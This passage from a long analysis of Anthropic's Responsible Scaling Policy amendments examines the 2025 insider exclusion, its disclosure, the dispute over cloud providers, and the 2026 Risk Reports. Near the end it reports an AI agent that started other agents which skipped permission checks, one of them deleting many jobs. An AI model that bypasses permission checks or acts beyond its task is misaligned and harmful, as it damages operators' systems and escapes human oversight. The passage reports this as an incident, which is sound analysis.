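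Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic to this and proposed that companies specify a public comment period, even a short one, before a change takes effect. If Anthropic had published the amendment on 14 May for two weeks of comment, the old footnote would have stayed in force until 28 May. The company would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old standard or delay the release by six days.

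## Checking disclosure: what the public was told and where

In version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised to update the public version "before any changes take effect" and to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". That promise applied to version 2.1. Version 2.1 kept the same wording, so the promise also applied to version 2.2.

The promise sets no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could post a new version a minute before it takes effect. It also doesn't require the company to give reasons for a change or announce it anywhere else. But because it covers "any differences," Anthropic must disclose even small ones.

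### Did Anthropic publish in time?

The public record doesn't show when Anthropic posted either version. On its updates page, Anthropic lists only the dates they took effect, 31 March and 14 May 2025, and it dates its notes on the changes the same way.

In a news post on 15 October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the previous version of the policy, 2.0, "today", and that version took effect the same day. If the company did the same in 2025, the public had at most a few hours' notice.

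Version 2.2 was public by 22 May, because Obsolete discussed it that day and Anthropic linked to it from its report on activating ASL-3. It could have been uploaded up to eight days late, though nothing suggests that it was. A dated copy of the page in a web archive could narrow that range. Anthropic could also give both dates, as it did in March 2026 for its policy on reporting noncompliance, which it had released internally in February and then posted publicly.

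### Where a reader could learn about version 2.2

By late May 2025, Anthropic had described the new insider rule in several places, but few of them explained that the rule was new.

| Place | Says that the rule changed? | Defines "sophisticated" by access? | Gives the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates page | Yes, and quotes the old exclusion | No | No, but refers readers to the changelog |
| Changelog in version 2.2 | Yes, and quotes the old exclusion | No | Yes |
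| Redline | Yes, by marking the altered words | Yes | Probably, since it seems to include the changelog |
| Footnote in version 2.2 | No, gives only the new rule | Yes | No |
| ASL-3 launch post, main text | No | No | No |
| ASL-3 report | No, gives only the new rule | Yes, in an appendix | No |

The updates page lists the people the standard used to exclude and those it excludes now, so readers can see that the exclusion grew. Anthropic calls the revision "minor" on that page but does not describe it that way in the changelog, the other written notice.

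The notices are accurate, but neither explains that "sophisticated" refers to access, not skill, and this detail determines how large the change is. The policy defines the term this way in a footnote on page 9 and gives the reason for the change ten pages later, at the end.

The changelog also omits the change from "most" to "basic" insider risk and the looser wording about future improvements. Anthropic therefore did not keep its promise, taken literally, to log "any differences". The redline makes up for much of this because it marks each altered word. Greenblatt directed readers to it on 23 May, so outsiders could see the full edit within nine days of the effective date.

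The executive summary of version 2.2 could mislead someone who reads only that part. Its description of what "this update" does is about capability thresholds and is identical to the one in version 2.1. The summary does not mention insiders.

Many more people presumably read about the launch of Claude Opus 4 than read the policy's changelog. In the main text of its launch post, Anthropic wrote that its security controls mainly target sophisticated non-state actors and that it would keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". From that text, a careful reader could infer that some work on insiders remained, but not that the standard had covered some of those insiders until eight days before the post.

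Anthropic is more candid about the rule in the longer ASL-3 report, which states that sophisticated and state-compromised insiders are out of scope, refers readers to version 2.2 for the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders, and reprints the definitions in an appendix. The report attributes the list of attackers to the policy but does not mention that the list had just changed.

The safeguards report accompanied the first use of ASL-3, and readers wanted to know whether Anthropic had done what it said it would do. For that purpose, the standard's earlier wording matters as much as the current wording. A defender could say that such a report should describe the current standard and leave its history to the changelog, as most technical reports do. But Anthropic could have covered the earlier wording with one sentence it had already written for the updates page.

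### Version 2.1: a gain on the web page, an exchange in the changelog

The March amendment has a different disclosure problem. Anthropic's updates page lists the new weapons threshold, the split in the research threshold, and "a general commitment to reevaluate" its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The list omits Anthropic's decision to drop an older commitment to define the next level's tests in advance. The changelog reports both the new commitment and the dropped one, and explains why Anthropic dropped it.

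So readers of the web page saw the duty Anthropic took on but not the one it gave up in exchange, which was in the changelog. Unlike the entry for version 2.2, the web entry for version 2.1 doesn't refer readers to the changelog, so they had less reason to look there.

Anthropic included the sentence about the dropped commitment in version 2.1's changelog, on the last page, rather than adding it later in response to criticism. Version 2.2 repeats it word for word. If the company published version 2.1 on time, the information had been public for more than seven weeks when Lovely criticized the change.

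The updates page lists no redline for version 2.1, which complicates Obsolete's correction to Lovely's article. The correction says Anthropic discussed the dropped commitment in a redline linked from that page. Lovely was most likely looking at the redline for version 2.2, because each new version reprints the earlier changelog entries. But that redline compares the May policy with the March one, so anyone who wanted to see what had changed between October 2024 and March 2025 had to compare those two versions themselves.

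That comparison shows differences that the changelog omits, including the deleted reference to "representative tasks" and the removed expectation of stronger security for automated research. Another is in the row about misaligned goals. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need a "strong" affirmative case, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". Version 2.1 made the case mandatory for AI R&D-4 but removed both of those phrases. Their removal probably matters less than the new requirement, but the phrase about accountability implied that someone would answer for the argument, and the new text has no equivalent there.

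Anthropic introduced the March changelog entry as a list of "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete, but it had promised to record every change.

Anthropic has since written some fuller notices. In July 2026, it explained on the updates page that it no longer had to share full, unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff and would instead share them with at least 200 employees. Unlike the March 2025 entry, this one gives the old duty and its weaker replacement in the same sentence. In April 2026, the company also wrote that it would log future changes on the page and in the policy's changelog.

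### Were the changes made "quietly"?

Two critics, Lovely and Greenblatt, used the word "quietly" within a day of each other. Lovely put it in the headline of his article about the dropped commitment, and Greenblatt opened his post by writing that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its ASL-3 security requirements.

Later in the same post, Greenblatt thanked Anthropic for keeping a public page of policy updates, explaining its changes and making them easy to see. He also thought most other AI companies had worse safety policies. These remarks are compatible with his complaint, since a company can keep a good public record and still do little to publicize an important change. His larger objection was that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it.

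Lovely's version of the charge needed further correction. He had asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back "without public scrutiny". Even after the correction about the redline, a reader of Obsolete wanted a clearer one and correctly pointed out that Anthropic had put the change in its changelog, "albeit not so explicitly on their website".

Anthropic disclosed the changes but did not draw attention to them, and the charge that it made them "quietly" is fair only in that sense. The company published both policies in full and admitted in writing that it was dropping a commitment and widening an exclusion. It had given version 2.0 its own news post and called it "a significant update", but when it launched its first ASL-3 model, it left the week-old change to the ASL-3 standard out of the main text of its announcement.

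On the updates page, at least, the charge is stronger against the March notice than the May one. Anthropic left the loss out of the March notice altogether, whereas in May it disclosed that an exclusion had grown, though not by how much. But the May amendment had the more immediate consequence, so its absence from the launch post matters more than a similar absence would have in March.

Lovely suggested flagging more clearly any change significant enough to need the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But every change to the policy goes through the same approval process, so his suggestion would mean flagging everything. Flagging each change that removes or narrows a duty, and naming that duty in the most prominent notice, would work better. The May entry on the updates page would nearly meet that standard, lacking only the definition of "sophisticated", while the March entry would not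 meet it.

### What California's SB 53 would have required

In May 2025, Anthropic's commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law requires large developers of the most advanced models to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and it provides civil penalties for violations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

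The law requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. If the law had applied to version 2.2, the deadline would have been 13 June 2025, more than three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own promise is stricter about timing, because it requires publication before the change takes effect, but it does not require a justification. Anthropic nevertheless published a two-sentence explanation in the changelog in May. That would arguably have satisfied the law, which sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

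A company that considers a revision minor may conclude that it is not "material" and therefore needs no justification. Greenblatt disputed that Anthropic's change was minor, and removing a class of attackers from a security standard looks material on any ordinary reading. But the developer would make that judgment first, and outsiders would struggle to challenge it without knowing how many employees the change affected.

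SB 53 also addresses insiders. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorized transfer by "internal or external parties". An engineer who copies the weights to sell them is an internal party, so a framework that only declared such engineers out of scope might not meet this requirement. Anthropic could probably have met it by describing the controls it already had, such as two-party approval, because the law requires a description but does not set a level of protection.

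The law could also have made it matter more whether Anthropic complied with the old wording before 14 May. The law firm ZwillGen notes that large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. That rule would penalize a false assurance, but it would not by itself require a company to disclose that it had fallen short.

### What the EU's Code of Practice would have required

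Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter goes further than SB 53 on insiders. The table uses 14 May as the date Anthropic confirmed version 2.2.

| | Anthropic's promise | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the changed framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where managing the risk requires it |
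| Deadline for version 2.2 | Before 14 May 2025 | 13 June 2025, if the change is material | 21 May 2025, five business days after confirmation |
| Reasons | Not required | Required | Required |
| Insiders | No separate rule | Describe protection against internal parties | Include insider threats in the security goal and take measures against them |

The Code requires a company to keep a changelog that explains how and why it updated its framework, with a version number and a date. Version 2.2 already had all of these. Under the Code, the AI Office would have received the new text by the day before Claude Opus 4 came out, but it could not have delayed the amendment.

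The rules on insiders would have been harder to meet. A company that signs the Code must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders. An appendix lists security measures, among them background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Those are largely the people Anthropic excluded in May 2025. A company may substitute other measures only if they achieve the same aim of protecting against insider threats.

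Anthropic could argue that it still protected against "basic" insiders, so insiders were on its list. That argument is weak because the appendix's checks are aimed at people with access. The company's actual controls, which did apply to those people, would have been a better answer. It could also have kept the narrower footnote in its voluntary policy and made a broader commitment in a separate framework written for regulators.

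Neither SB 53 nor the Code would have given the public a chance to object before the change took effect. SB 53 allows a company to explain a change after making it, and the Code's deadline starts after the company has made its decision. Greenblatt could have made the same complaint about a last-minute change under either.

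## Settling who counts as an insider: the dispute over cloud providers

In May 2025 Anthropic defined "basic" and "sophisticated" insiders without defining "insider" itself. The omission led to a public dispute because many copies of Claude's weights run on other companies' machines. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was probably falling short of its commitment to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams. He thought the weights were probably not safe from such teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft if a senior executive there backed the attempt. Two Anthropic employees replied that the May amendment had excluded this scenario from the standard.

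Habryka published his argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centers would also host Claude. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier. He objected that the company's conduct did not match its written policy. He didn't consider its choices especially reckless, and he had long thought its security commitments unrealistically ambitious.

### The case that Anthropic fell short

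The ASL-3 standard makes no exception for corporate espionage teams at Anthropic's own suppliers. Amazon and Google offered Claude in many regions of their clouds, so Habryka inferred that the model's weights were stored in many of their ordinary data centers. Those companies control the buildings, the machines and the records of who enters. He reasoned that a team with an executive's support would have almost unlimited physical access, and that ordinary data-center hardware could not withstand a competent team with that access.

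Anthropic cannot escape the standard by hosting its weights elsewhere. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic requires itself to document how its models will meet the security criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that partners must have security controls equivalent to its own. It listed, among others:

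- role-based access and approval before anyone gains access to a model deployment
- review of code by more than one person
- separation of Anthropic's systems from others
- audit logs and penetration testing (simulated attacks)
- protections against insider threats

These controls mainly protect a cloud company against its own rogue employees. In Habryka's scenario, the order comes from an executive who wants the weights, so a colleague's approval is less reassuring because both people may answer to that executive. The controls would still help if the hardware enforced them or if someone outside the cloud company had to agree. Anthropic did not explain in the report which controls work that way. It considered six routes of attack, including attacks on cloud providers, but none in which the provider is the attacker.

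Habryka also considered whether the cloud companies might fall under the exclusion for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to build novel attacks. He objected that no state would be backing the theft, that the theft would not require a novel attack, and that a list including Amazon and Google could hardly be limited to ten groups. The second objection is weak, because the exclusion depends on what a group can do, and a large technology company may well qualify. A company could also have state-level resources without a state's backing. The third objection is stronger. Neither Anthropic employee relied on this exclusion.

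### Clinton's and Karnofsky's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. The Stack reported that he had held the top security post until Anthropic hired Vitaly Gudanets. Clinton wrote that Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the partners Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

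Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with high-level executive support. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was complying. He remained skeptical but accepted that publishing more detail about security can help attackers. Habryka reported that Clinton then replied very briefly that the 14 May update addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

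Clinton's two answers are compatible, but he defended a different claim in each. Anthropic could apply identical protections in every data center and still leave the same attackers out of scope in all of them, so his first answer didn't settle whether the standard covered a cloud executive. His second answer implied that it didn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked mainly on the policy at Anthropic, also replied that Habryka's scenario was out of scope. He thought the policy's last page, which contains the changelog entry for 14 May, made this clear. He wrote that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. Karnofsky was the employee mentioned earlier whose main concern was individuals and small terrorist groups.

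Neither man was one of the two officers who can settle what the policy means. Karnofsky wrote that it was not up to him to judge compliance, and he gave his view as an impression.

### Three meanings of "insider"

Both replies depend on treating at least some people at cloud companies as insiders. Habryka had assumed the term meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its employees and contractors. The discussion produced three readings of the term, with different consequences for his scenario.

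| Who is an "insider"? | Must Anthropic protect the weights against cloud executives? | Was Anthropic in compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Yes, because they could direct a corporate espionage team | Only if its protections would hold against such a team; Habryka thought they probably would not |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Yes, unless the executives have that authorization | Only if its protections would hold against partner staff without authorization; Karnofsky's impression was that they would |
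| Anyone with access to machines that process the weights | No, if they have such access or can request it | Yes as far as those executives are concerned, however weak the protections |

The policy's wording favors the staff reading. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and refers to "employees" when it explains the exclusion in the changelog. In the ASL-2 standard, it covers vendors under "supply chain" and its insider risk program under "workforce".

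Habryka said he had discussed the policy with about 5 to 15 people, many with cybersecurity backgrounds, and was confident that Karnofsky's reading was unusual. Answers from Claude and Google's Gemini supported his view. This is modest evidence, since he did not choose the people at random and a chatbot's answer can depend on how the user frames the question. But it suggests that an ordinary reader of the policy would not have expected "insider" to include another company's executives.

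Karnofsky had some support for a broader meaning. He searched for "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought was closer to his reading. He also considered people with authorized access a natural category, because they are hard to protect against for similar reasons, whoever employs them. A search of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, posted in the discussion, gave a mixed result. RAND gives company employees as an *example* of insider threats, which implies there are others, but almost everywhere else it mentions only employees.

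Anthropic itself used "insider" more broadly when it required partners to have "insider threat protections", since a cloud company's insiders are presumably its own staff. But that passage doesn't help Anthropic much here, because it requires protection against those people, while the footnote exempts Anthropic from guarding against some of them.

Under the machine-access reading, the footnote's definition of a sophisticated insider applies literally, regardless of who employs the person. Habryka first thought this was roughly Anthropic's position, and called it an extreme stretch of the word "insider", though "not wholly inconsistent". Neither employee endorsed it outright.

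If access alone makes someone a sophisticated insider, then in Habryka's extreme example, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies, ask them not to use the weights, and still meet its standard. Karnofsky later pointed out that an attacker's being out of scope does not mean Anthropic would ignore a theft. That is surely true, but the dispute was about what Anthropic's policy obliged it to prevent.

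### Karnofsky narrows his reading

Habryka pressed Karnofsky on the footnote's wording, which refers to access to *systems that process* model weights. He argued that data-center executives have access to such systems, even if nobody has authorized them to use the weights. Karnofsky answered that he had associated sophisticated insiders with authorized access to the weights. He did not know, "even after asking around", why the footnote was worded differently.

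This was a significant admission from someone who worked on the policy, because the definition determined which people the standard left out. Karnofsky's version broadens the text by extending "insider" beyond the internal employees the footnote is attached to, and narrows it by reducing "systems that process model weights" to the weights themselves.

Karnofsky's reading would make the exclusion smaller at Anthropic while extending it to some people at other companies. Greenblatt had worried in May that the phrase about systems might include a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. If only people with authorized access to the weights count, the standard still requires protection against an engineer who maintains the servers without that permission. But that reading is not in the policy, and an informal comment does not bind the officers who apply the policy.

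Karnofsky thought the people covered by the standard included employees of partner organizations who have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was "highly protected" against them and broadly met the letter and spirit of the standard, though he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' security.

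The clarification weakened the original reply. Habryka had described a team that could reach the machines because an executive supported it, but few of its members would have permission to access the weights. On Karnofsky's reading, the standard covers the members without that permission. The May amendment would then exclude the scenario only if someone with authorized access took part. Otherwise, Anthropic has to rely on the factual claim that its protections would hold.

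Habryka wondered whether Anthropic thought the top executives at these companies had authorized access, perhaps because it could not use the companies' computers otherwise. He found this idea very confusing, and gave as examples Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Karnofsky replied that several of Habryka's statements seemed wrong or missed his intended meaning, but that he preferred not to go through them all. He never said whether these executives had authorization. Habryka thought most executives and data-center managers probably lacked it, so he still doubted that Anthropic was meeting its standard.

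### How many people the word takes in

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider included roughly 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100 when they read the policy. He did not show how he arrived at these figures. If they are about right, Karnofsky's definition puts 20 to 60 times as many people outside the standard.

Karnofsky did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and he expected fewer outsiders than Anthropic insiders to fall under the definition. By that estimate, if 100 people at Anthropic have authorized access, adding the partners' staff would bring the total to fewer than 200. Counting everyone who can reach the machines could still give a far higher number, so it matters whether the footnote means access to the weights or to the systems.

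The number also affects Anthropic's argument that too few people could steal the weights to matter. With the invented rate used earlier, a 1 in 10,000 chance per person per year, the results are:

| People outside the standard | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 50 to 100 (what Habryka and others expected) | 0.5% to 1% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 (Habryka's estimate for the broader meaning) | 18% to 26% |

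The rate is probably too high for cloud staff who only work near the machines, since most of them would have to get past further protections. But even at a tenth of the rate, 2,000 to 3,000 people would create a yearly risk of about 2% to 3%. To justify such a risk, Anthropic would need evidence about its partners' security, which the changelog does not mention.

After Karnofsky clarified that he meant authorized access, Habryka lowered his number. He thought there might still be hundreds of people with the opportunity and motive to get the weights, including some who were clearly outside Anthropic and excluded as sophisticated insiders. In a footnote, he acknowledged that the number might be only in the tens, because he did not know whom Anthropic considered authorized. That would concern him less, but only slightly less if the group included the top executives, whose companies have the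 strongest motive.

### Whether cloud protections would hold

On the staff and authorized-access readings, compliance depends on how well cloud systems restrict the people who run them. In the discussion, a defender of those systems cited Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its personnel, even those with the highest privileges, can access customers' data. The hardware enforces this restriction, so a manager cannot waive it. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The defender concluded that permission to enter a server room does not give someone access to the data on the servers.

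Habryka agreed that an executive could not simply walk up and take the weights. But he thought data-center hardware was not yet secure against a capable team with unlimited physical access, and he cited a paper that Anthropic had written with the security company Irregular. The paper sets out design principles for "confidential inference", which uses specialized security technology to protect model weights and users' data while a model runs. Habryka thought Anthropic would not have needed to describe such protections if its cloud partners already had them.

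The paper is weaker evidence than he suggested, because a company may publish a design for better protection even when its existing protection meets the standard in force, and "highly protected" does not mean invulnerable. The Nitro review is also limited, because it covers Amazon's system and doesn't show how well Google's or Microsoft's would perform, though the defender meant it to represent any competent cloud provider. Habryka suspected that Microsoft's security was worse than Amazon's or Google's, but stressed that he was not confident.

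In a separate discussion, another critic objected that Habryka had inferred too much from the absence of a "zero trust" arrangement, in which a customer's security does not depend on trusting the provider. Many businesses lack one and instead use compensating controls, other technical and organizational measures that reduce the same risk. For example, Anthropic might have checked thoroughly that Amazon's own defenses against insiders work. The critic noted that the cloud providers also run classified systems for the US government, and asked Habryka to explain why the existing controls were insufficient.

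Habryka answered that, as far as he knew, Claude ran in ordinary data centers and not only in the high-security ones built for government. He offered to bet at 2-to-1 odds on the judgment of an independent expert both sides trusted. He thought it unlikely but not impossible that Anthropic had negotiated special protections with its providers. The critic's point about the burden of proof is fair, because Habryka had no inside knowledge of the arrangements. But the policy also puts a burden on Anthropic, which must document how it meets the standard in partners' data centers. That documentation could have resolved most of the factual dispute, perhaps through an outside auditor if publishing it would help attackers.

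### An unlikely attack can still be in scope

Karnofsky doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve a theft before AI became far more capable. Another critic told Habryka that a company in Microsoft's position would lose more from being caught than it could gain by stealing, and that its executives would risk prison.

Habryka largely agreed that an attempt was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable espionage team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He thought such a theft would be a scandal on the scale of Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a fraud the company committed despite enormous potential losses. If the yearly chance of an attempt stayed at 6%, it would come to about 27% over five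 years, though an attempt could fail.

Anthropic's standard names groups of attackers without limiting them to those likely to try, so an unlikely attacker is still in scope. Habryka added that if corporate espionage teams are in scope, it would be strange to leave out the companies with the most to gain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete in AI, so they have more use for Claude's weights than a carmaker does.

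Karnofsky's view of the threat could still justify a narrower policy. If the main concern is small terrorist groups, Anthropic might reasonably decide not to spend much on defending Claude from its cloud providers. Habryka thought excluding major US competitors from the policy would be "a fine call to make", but he objected that Anthropic had not stated that choice clearly enough for readers to recognize it.

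### Why the comparison of wording missed it

A reader who compared versions 2.1 and 2.2 would have seen that two broad exclusions replaced one narrow one, but would probably have missed the question of whether cloud staff count as insiders. The word "insider" appears in both footnotes, so a redline would not have marked it.

Until 14 May 2025, the meaning of "insider" made little difference to Habryka's scenario. Version 2.1 excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, so the exclusion did not cover a cloud executive who wanted the weights for commercial reasons, whether or not the executive counted as an insider. Once Anthropic excluded people based on their access, the undefined word could decide whether the standard applied to employees of three other companies. On Habryka's figures, that question involves many more people than he had thought the exclusion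 covered.

Anyone judging an amendment therefore has to examine the unchanged words that a new exclusion relies on. For each undefined term, they can work out the smallest and largest groups it might plausibly describe and check whether the company's stated reason holds for both. Anthropic's reason, which concerns a small number of employees, might hold for a few dozen of its own engineers. It does not cover managers at a cloud company, who are not Anthropic's employees and may work for a competitor.

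Habryka proposed three remedies, in order of preference: an explicit exception for major cloud providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy, and he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had led the development of the policy that followed. But the dispute had led him to think that the existing policy was probably too detailed, since it is hard to know in advance which precautions will matter most. A less detailed policy would give Anthropic more room to adapt but give outsiders fewer specific promises to check.

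## Following the exclusion into the 2026 policy

The footnote excluding employees with access to the weights stayed in force for a little over nine months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped the formal ASL-3 Security Standard and set out a table matching dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It also promised regular Risk Reports on its models and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

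Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July 2026 and didn't mention insiders in any of their changelog entries. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the term "sophisticated insiders" appears only in the reprinted changelog entry from May 2025. In the appendix on AI Safety Levels, Anthropic explains that it still uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models, but no longer to specify what future models will need. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

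### Where the exclusion went

Anthropic moved the exclusion out of the policy and into its *Risk Report* (2026), the first report under the new policy, which covers the position in February. In an appendix on the security of weights, Anthropic writes that its ASL-3 protections address non-state attackers and "unsophisticated insiders", a new name for basic insiders. Sophisticated insiders remain out of scope, and Anthropic still defines them by access, including both people who have permanent access and people who can request temporary access.

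During the dispute over cloud providers, Karnofsky had promised to seek clearer wording. But the 2026 policy left unchanged the phrase he could not explain, about systems that *process* weights.

The report also contains a new inconsistency. One page before that definition, Anthropic lists the excluded insiders as "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" to these systems. If "sophisticated" already covers everyone with persistent access, the second half of the phrase is redundant. The phrase makes more sense if "sophisticated" simply means skilled. An engineer of average skill who must request access each time would then be in scope on one page and out of scope on the next. In the hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, up to 270 people are in that position.

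The exclusion's function has also changed. Under version 2.2, it helped decide whether Anthropic met a standard, and if Anthropic fell short, it had to restrict deployment and pause some training. In the Risk Report, the exclusion describes the limits of Anthropic's defenses, and no automatic pause depends on it. This applies even to Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic now governs all its models under version 3, including older ones.

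### A new reason for the gap

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the dangers at this level did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it wrote that defending against such insiders, and against the most capable state attackers, would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Anthropic was more direct in its August 2026 Risk Report, acknowledging that neither it nor any other frontier developer can yet meet that standard, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

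Both reasons could be true, but Anthropic can leave the gap open indefinitely only if protection against these employees is unnecessary. If the company hasn't managed to provide it yet, the gap is a shortcoming that becomes more serious as the models improve. The newer reason fits Karnofsky's recollection that stopping sophisticated technical employees had been unrealistic in the time available. That makes it more plausible that feasibility influenced the May amendment, although Anthropic did not cite it then.

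Habryka had earlier reached a similar conclusion, calling the security commitments unrealistically ambitious. On this view, dropping them removed little real protection because the company was never going to meet them.

The verdict is probably right that a fast-growing company serving models from many data centers cannot protect against every insider. It is less convincing for version 2.1's narrower promise to mitigate "most" insider risk. RAND recommends practical measures against employees with access, but these would slow research, so "unachievable" may partly mean that Anthropic was unwilling to accept slower research while competing with other developers.

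### What the Risk Reports reveal about theft

In February, Anthropic listed ten notable security controls. About half would obstruct an engineer who has permission to be there:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments
- a second employee's approval for access
- rules that stop anyone from storing weights outside the company's security perimeter
- a list of approved software, which is all that employees' devices can run
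- central monitoring for unusual activity

The other controls, such as hardware keys and hourly logins for privileged accounts, mainly stop people who have stolen someone else's credentials. The blogger's summary of the August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the caveats concern the controls that matter most for stopping insiders.

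*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why the company expects theft to become harder to prevent. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, its models are improving faster than its defenses, and its efforts to block other ways of copying or misusing a model make theft more attractive by comparison. The first reason is directly relevant to Habryka's concern about cloud providers.

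The reports also contain new evidence on the May 2025 argument that universal jailbreaks are a more likely route to unguarded models than theft. Anthropic had expected that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks might be available for at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. In February 2026, it reported that it knew of none since launching its new filters in May 2025, though it had taken longer than it hoped to fix some that researchers found privately. With fewer known jailbreaks than expected, theft accounts for a larger share of whatever risk remains.

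Anthropic also addressed a possibility Greenblatt had raised, that a thief might pass the model on to many people. Anthropic considered this unlikely because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company noticing and shutting it down. This is a reasonable answer for a website selling access to Claude, but a weaker one for a file that people copy privately, since Anthropic could not delete it from their machines. A terrorist group could also use the weights without sharing them. For that case, Anthropic relies on theft being very challenging for "the majority of attackers", which offers little reassurance about employees with access.

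The largest lapse that Anthropic disclosed began in May 2025. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rate the models' answers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, and only their own employers had vetted them. Neither a jailbreak nor a theft caused the lapse. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

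These contractors never had the weights, so the insider footnote would not have helped. But the episode shows that the changelog's comparison was incomplete. Anthropic had compared jailbreaks with theft as ways for large numbers of people to get a model without safeguards, and had overlooked access that Anthropic itself granted.

### What Anthropic promised and what it recommended

The table in version 3.0 has one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding language about insiders is in the industry column.

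| Measure | Column | Does it bind Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Anthropic's plan, for weapons | Yes, but these protections do not aim to stop employees with access |
| Record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for concerning behavior by insiders | Anthropic's plan, for automated research | Only as a goal, which Anthropic can revise |
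| Make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe | Industry recommendation, for automated research | No, except in certain situations involving competitors |

Anthropic writes that the last measure would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This measure is in the column of industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally, so the passage is not a promise by Anthropic.

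*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, lists the ASL-3 protections among Anthropic's unilateral commitments but describes the duty at the automated-research threshold as *pursuing* the goals in the Roadmap. Anthropic's own table is firmer, saying that the company "will" achieve comprehensive monitoring. GovAI's reading is better, because Anthropic explains in a footnote that the column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, and it calls the Roadmap's goals "not hard commitments".

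The promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections may still help protect against insiders. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could relax a control that the policy did not name, as long as it still met the standard against the attackers in scope. In version 3.0, it promises to keep measures "equally or more robust" over time. It must also follow the practices it describes in a Risk Report, or track and report noteworthy changes. If Anthropic stopped requiring a second person's approval for access to weights, it should now have to disclose this, even though the control partly protects against people who are out of scope. However, Anthropic writes in its Roadmap that it cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

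The monitoring goal covers the people the old standard left out, because it applies to all insiders whatever their access, and Anthropic counts AI systems as insiders. Monitoring protects less than preventing theft does, since nobody can recall weights once they have been stolen. It works best alongside limits on outgoing data.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but when the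 report was published, its monitoring still did not cover every employee on such clusters.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed levels

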